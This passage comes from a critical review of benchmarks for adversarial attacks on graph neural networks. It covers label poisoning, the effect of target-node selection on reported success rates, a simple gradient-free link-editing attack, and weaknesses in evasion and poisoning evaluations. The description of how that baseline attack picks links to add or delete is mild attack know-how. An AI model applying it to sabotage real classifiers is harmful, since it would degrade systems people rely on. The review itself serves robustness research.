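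Tuning also changed which attack was best. Lingam and colleagues designed an attack that chooses labels by solving a simplified linear model exactly, and a restricted version that swaps labels between only two classes. With 15 per cent of the labels changed, an untuned GCN had 59.1 per cent accuracy under the unrestricted attack and 65.5 per cent under the restricted one. Against a tuned GCN, the restricted attack did more damage, apparently because the unrestricted one had exploited peculiarities of the untuned model. Under the corrected evaluation, the new attacks still beat the older ones, by up to 8 points according to the paper's abstract and up to 13 according to its results section, so label poisoning is a real threat even though earlier studies measured it badly.

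### How the choice of targets changes the success rate

Ngo and colleagues applied similar care to attacks on links in their benchmark of May 2026. It covers six data sets and seven attacks, including their own simple baseline. The paper lists nine defences, though its abstract gives the number as eight. The benchmark's 453,461 experiments are training runs, of which 354,501 served only to choose hyperparameters. The other 98,960 tested the attacks, mostly over five data splits with three runs each.

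Most studies of attacks on single nodes follow the Nettack study and target 40 correctly classified nodes: the 10 that the model classifies with the largest margin over the next class, the 10 with the smallest margin, and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this selection seldom includes well-connected nodes, so they use 50 targets: 10 each with the highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin, and smallest margin, plus 10 chosen at random.

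Measured robustness depends heavily on the target's degree. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified under Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD evasion attacks, averaged over four undefended GNNs.

| Links of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 |

The figures for targets with more than nine links are erratic, probably because there are few such targets. In the poisoning tests on the three smaller citation networks, attacks succeeded on only 5 to 28 per cent of the high-degree group, even without a defence.

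Changing the mix of targets therefore changes the reported success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 15 per cent of high-degree targets, 85 per cent of low-degree ones, 40 per cent of those with large margins, 80 per cent of those with small margins and 60 per cent of random ones. The usual 40 targets give a success rate of 60 per cent, and the new 50 give 56 per cent, for the same model and attack. In the benchmark, selecting by degree lowered success rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on PubMed. For PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three edits, the difference was 26 points.

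Ngo and colleagues conclude that the usual selection overstates both the strength of attacks and the fragility of GNNs. This is right if the aim is to predict what would happen in denser networks or to well-connected nodes, but it is less clear for Cora itself. A random sample of Cora contains few hubs because Cora has few hubs, whereas the 10 best-connected of the more than 2,000 papers in the test set make up a fifth of the new selection. Neither selection estimates the share of papers in the graph that an attacker could get misclassified. Success rates by degree are more useful because a reader can weight them to match any network.

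Even a classifier that weighs evidence correctly would show some decline with degree, and the benchmark has no reference classifier to distinguish justified prediction changes from brittleness.

Tuning the victim model changed the results here too, by 5.2 points on average and by as much as 19, but not in a consistent direction. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, while some were harder to attack on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues always tuned on the clean graph, even for poisoning, where a defender would have only the edited one. This probably makes little difference, since each graph had at most five edits.

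### A baseline without gradients

The simple baseline, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate model. For each edit, it randomly adds or deletes a link. To add one, it samples nodes that are not neighbours of the target and picks the one with the most links. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the link to the one whose features, together with those of its own neighbours, have the largest total. It took about 2 seconds to attack 50 targets on PubMed with one edit each, compared with 424 seconds for Nettack.

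The baseline was the weakest attack overall against undefended GNNs on the smaller citation networks. With five edits on Cora, it made a GCN misclassify 32 per cent of the targets, compared with 64 per cent for Nettack. But with one edit, it was the best of the seven attacks against PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of aggregating neighbours. It made PNA misclassify 33 per cent of the targets on Cora and 39 per cent on Citeseer. The baseline's preference for hubs may explain both results, because a GCN gives less weight to neighbours with many links and PNA may not.

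The baseline did surprisingly well against defended models. Ngo and colleagues report that it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings on the citation networks. But these settings cover only three defended models, and many of the wins came against one of them, GRAND, where the baseline was the best attack in 26 of 30 tests. Across eight defences, Nettack had the best average rank.

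Ngo and colleagues see the baseline's success as a reason to doubt how much progress more complex attacks represent. Another possible explanation is that the complex attacks targeted the wrong model, since their edits were chosen to fool an undefended surrogate and then applied to a defended GNN. An attacker who knew the defence could target it directly. The benchmark includes a version of PR-BCD that does this, but its results differed only marginally from those of the ordinary version, so the mismatch between surrogate and victim may not be the whole explanation. Ngo and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat each particular defence outside their scope, so their figures measure robustness against an attacker who does not know about the defence and may overstate robustness against one who does.

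### Reading the benchmark's evasion results

The benchmark keeps the transductive setting. Each model trains on the clean graph, including the targets, and the evasion test then applies it to the same graph with only the attacker's changes. A defence that stored the clean graph would therefore get a perfect score.

None of the tested defences does this explicitly. Ngo and colleagues left out defences based on robust training, which include adversarial training, because such defences need a clean graph that a defender facing poisoning would not have. But GRAND may benefit in a milder way, because it repeatedly perturbs the input at random and trains the model to keep its predictions for unlabelled nodes consistent. Here the unlabelled nodes include the targets, so the model is trained to give them stable predictions based on their clean links.

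The results do not show whether this matters. If GRAND depended on being trained on the clean graph, it should do noticeably worse under poisoning, where it is trained on the perturbed graph. With one edit on Cora, its misclassification rate rose from 16.3 per cent under evasion to 20.8 per cent under poisoning, the largest rise among the nine defences. On Citeseer its rate rose by 3 percentage points, and the rates of three other defences rose by more. Keeping the targets out of the training graph would be a better test.

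Comparing attacks on the same undefended model is more reliable than comparing defences under evasion. The attacks are all run against the same weights, but the defences may differ in how much they learned from the clean targets.

A useless model can also have a low misclassification rate. On Chameleon, GNNGuard had a rate of zero against every attack because it had removed all the links. The rate covers only target nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not reflect any accuracy lost by discarding the links.

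The poisoning results avoid the memorisation problem but have another weakness. After each attack, Ngo and colleagues retrain the model and count a success if it misclassifies the target. Retraining can change the predictions for borderline nodes without any attack, and a fifth of the targets are the nodes with the smallest margins. The published procedure does not retrain on the clean graph as a control. On Squirrel, one edit raised the misclassification rate of the RUNG defence to 1.7 per cent under evasion and 13.6 per cent under poisoning. Squirrel has 217,073 edges, so changing one is unlikely to have altered what the model learned by that much, and much of the difference probably comes from retraining itself.
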